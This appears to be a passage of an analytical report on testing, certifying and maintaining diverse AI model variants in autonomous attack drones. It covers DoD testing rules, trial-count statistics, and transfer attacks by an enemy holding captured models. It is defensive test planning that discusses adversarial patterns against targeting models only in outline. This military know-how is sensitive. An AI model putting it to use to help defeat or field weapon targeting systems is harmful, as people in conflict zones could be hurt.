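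A separate testing requirement also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic testing for the department, can require further tests for each new or revised operating state. A change in how the system moves between states, such as from searching to attacking, may require new operational tests of the whole weapon.

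It is unclear how much testing a new set of weights would need under these rules. The drone might still have the same states and permitted moves between them, but a different model could make some of those moves at the wrong time. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in an emergency, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing requirements, so a replacement model issued after a drone is captured would still need tests.

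Before the Department of Defense fields a weapon, the directive also requires proof that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Developers who have built a process for this could also use it to replace a captured model.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on testing AI-enabled systems, tells testers to consider that repeated training on the same data can produce different models. They must also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for different platforms. A fleet with eight variants and two types of onboard computer could therefore have 16 converted models to check.

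The manual also calls for an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The set must include unfamiliar conditions and should grow over time. Each time testers add examples, they would have to run every variant in service on them to keep the evidence comparable.

These requirements would be hard to reconcile with the onboard training that Song and colleagues propose. In their design, a new model goes into service as soon as its accuracy on a validation set meets the manufacturer's requirement. Keeping the model on the vehicle helps hide it from attackers, but also means no independent tester examines it before use.

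According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. No revised version appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the best available guide. US senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter that a rapid revision could endanger US troops and allies, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing.

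A Senate committee has approved a bill that would write the current review process into law and specify testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The operational test office would be responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. With that budget, the office would struggle to examine several models for each weapon.

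### How many trials the variants need

Suppose testers want to show, with 95% confidence, that a model's error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers need enough error-free trials to make this chance no larger than α, the accepted risk of passing a bad model:

$$(1-p)^n\le\alpha\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

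With p = 0.01 and α = 0.05, n is 299. Each trial has to be a new situation, not another frame of the same video.

Testing eight variants separately takes 8 × 299 = 2,392 trials. Each test has a 5% risk of passing a bad variant, so the risk of passing at least one could be as high as 40%. To keep the combined risk at 5%, testers can divide the risk allowed in each test (α) by the number of variants, but each variant then needs more trials.

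| Variants | Total trials, 5% risk for each variant | Trials per variant, 5% risk for the whole set | Total trials, 5% risk for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| 3 | 897 | 408 | 1,224 |
| 8 | 2,392 | 505 | 4,040 |
| 50 | 14,950 | 688 | 34,400 |

Requiring zero errors also rejects good models. A variant with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 74% chance of getting through 299 trials without an error. Eight such variants have only a 9% chance of all passing. Testers could instead allow one error in 473 trials, which gives the same 95% confidence for each variant. All eight would then pass about half the time. A developer therefore has to expect some retesting or prepare more variants than the fleet needs.

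Testers can film 505 independent scenes once and run all eight variants on the recordings, which gives each variant the 505 trials it needs without flying 4,040 times. The calculation still holds if the variants make the same mistakes, because dividing α by the number of variants does not assume independent errors.

Recorded flights are less useful for testing variants when the model steers the drone. If one variant turns left where another turns right, a recording made with the first doesn't show the view the drone would have had with the second. Simulation can supply some of the missing views, but testers would still want some flights with every variant.

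Testers could save more by using a randomly chosen variant in each trial. After 299 trials without an error, they could be 95% confident that the average error rate across the fleet is below 1%. But one variant could still be much worse than the average. If the others never made an error, its error rate could be nearly 8% in a fleet of eight variants, or nearly 50% in a fleet of 50.

Another option is to test the training procedure. If testers examine 59 models it produced and find them all acceptable, the same formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its models are bad. This could make onboard training easier to approve, but up to one drone in 20 might still carry a bad model. The result holds only if the procedure stays the same.

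Using one variant's test results as evidence about another conflicts to some extent with the purpose of diversity. Good results for one variant are stronger evidence about another when the two behave alike, but diversity protects a fleet because the variants behave differently under attack. The best case for a defender would be variants that agree on ordinary images and differ only on altered ones. Testers could then share much of the evidence on ordinary performance, though they would first have to check that the variants agree on ordinary images.

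Reusing the same test set to choose among many candidates also makes it more likely that an inadequate model passes by chance. A model with a true error rate of 2% has about a 0.24% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. If a developer submits 50 such models, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 12%. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping a second set of scenes to retest the models that pass.

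Resistance to transfer attacks needs its own tests. With eight variants, testers have to craft attacks on each one and try them on the other seven, which makes 56 source-target pairs. Compound attacks add many more tests, because an enemy could hold any of 254 sets of one to seven variants. Computers can run most of these tests on digital images. Printing patterns and filming them outdoors for every set would be impractical, so testers would have to pick the most dangerous sets.

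### Keeping the variants in order

Maintenance crews need to know which model each drone carries and whether that model works with the rest of the drone's software. Eight models, three software releases and two camera types make 48 possible combinations, compared with six for a single model. A strict update policy can reduce the number of combinations in use, but drones that miss an update remain on old ones.

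A fault that affects only one variant takes longer to study. Suppose a drone fleet flies 10,000 hours a month and a fault occurs once every 1,000 hours. If all the drones run the same model, engineers see about ten examples a month. If the fault affects only one of eight equally used variants, that variant flies 1,250 hours a month and produces one or two examples. Engineers would need about eight months to collect ten, although the fault would also affect far fewer flights each month.

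Running the recording from a failed flight through the other seven models can help engineers find the cause. If those models recognize the truck, the fault is probably in the first model. If they all miss it, the cause may be the camera, the weather or a gap in the shared training data. A serious fault in one variant would also ground only an eighth of the fleet. The incident repository in the Senate bill, which the Arms Control Association says would track failures and near misses, would be more useful for finding causes if each report identified the variant.

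Operators have to learn what each drone can do. The Department of Defense requires operators and commanders to understand the capabilities and limitations of a weapon's autonomy. If one drone finds trucks under trees and another of the same type does not, an operator used to the first may trust the second too much. The defender could train operators on each variant or teach them to rely only on what all the variants do well. The second option is simpler but gives up part of what the better variants can do.

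Average performance can hide a weak variant. If seven variants each find 95% of trucks and the eighth finds 80%, the fleet average is 93%, but a unit that receives the eighth variant misses four times as many trucks as the others. The defender can exclude weak variants by setting a minimum standard, but must then train and test more candidates.

### The same effort spent on one model

Testers could run all 4,040 trials that eight variants need on a single model instead. If it made no errors, they could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 0.074%, compared with the 1% they could show for each variant. Engineers would also have only one set of faults to correct, and operators would have only one model's behavior to learn. These advantages are strong where ordinary mistakes, such as a drone attacking a civilian car, are the main danger.

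But that low error rate would apply only to conditions like those in the trials. An enemy with a captured copy looks for inputs the trials did not include, and an ordinary model may fail on nearly all of them even if it tested well, so the defender would need to spend some of the effort on hardening the model.

An adversarially trained model becomes more accurate than a fleet of eight variants on attacked images after about five captures, according to a rough comparison based on Abdelnabi and Fritz's results. After eight captures, it would be 14 percentage points more accurate on attacked images but still 8.5 points less accurate on all others. It would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 38% of images were attacked.

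This calculation probably favors the variants too much, because it leaves out the weaker results from Shan and colleagues' re-test and the costs of testing and upkeep. It also counts every image equally, although an enemy will put patterns on the targets that matter most, and missing one missile launcher may be worse than making many mistakes about ordinary trucks.

The first few variants give most of the protection against a single capture. If all variants are equally common, two-thirds of the fleet carries an uncaptured model when there are three variants, and seven-eighths does when there are eight. Testing eight instead of three raises the number of shared scenes from 408 to 505 and the number of source-target combinations from 6 to 56. But if the enemy captures four random drones before the defender can replace the models, an average of 20% of the fleet still carries an uncaptured variant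 with three variants, compared with 59% with eight. A force that rarely loses drones can therefore manage with a few variants, while one that loses them every week needs either many more variants or a supply of tested replacements.
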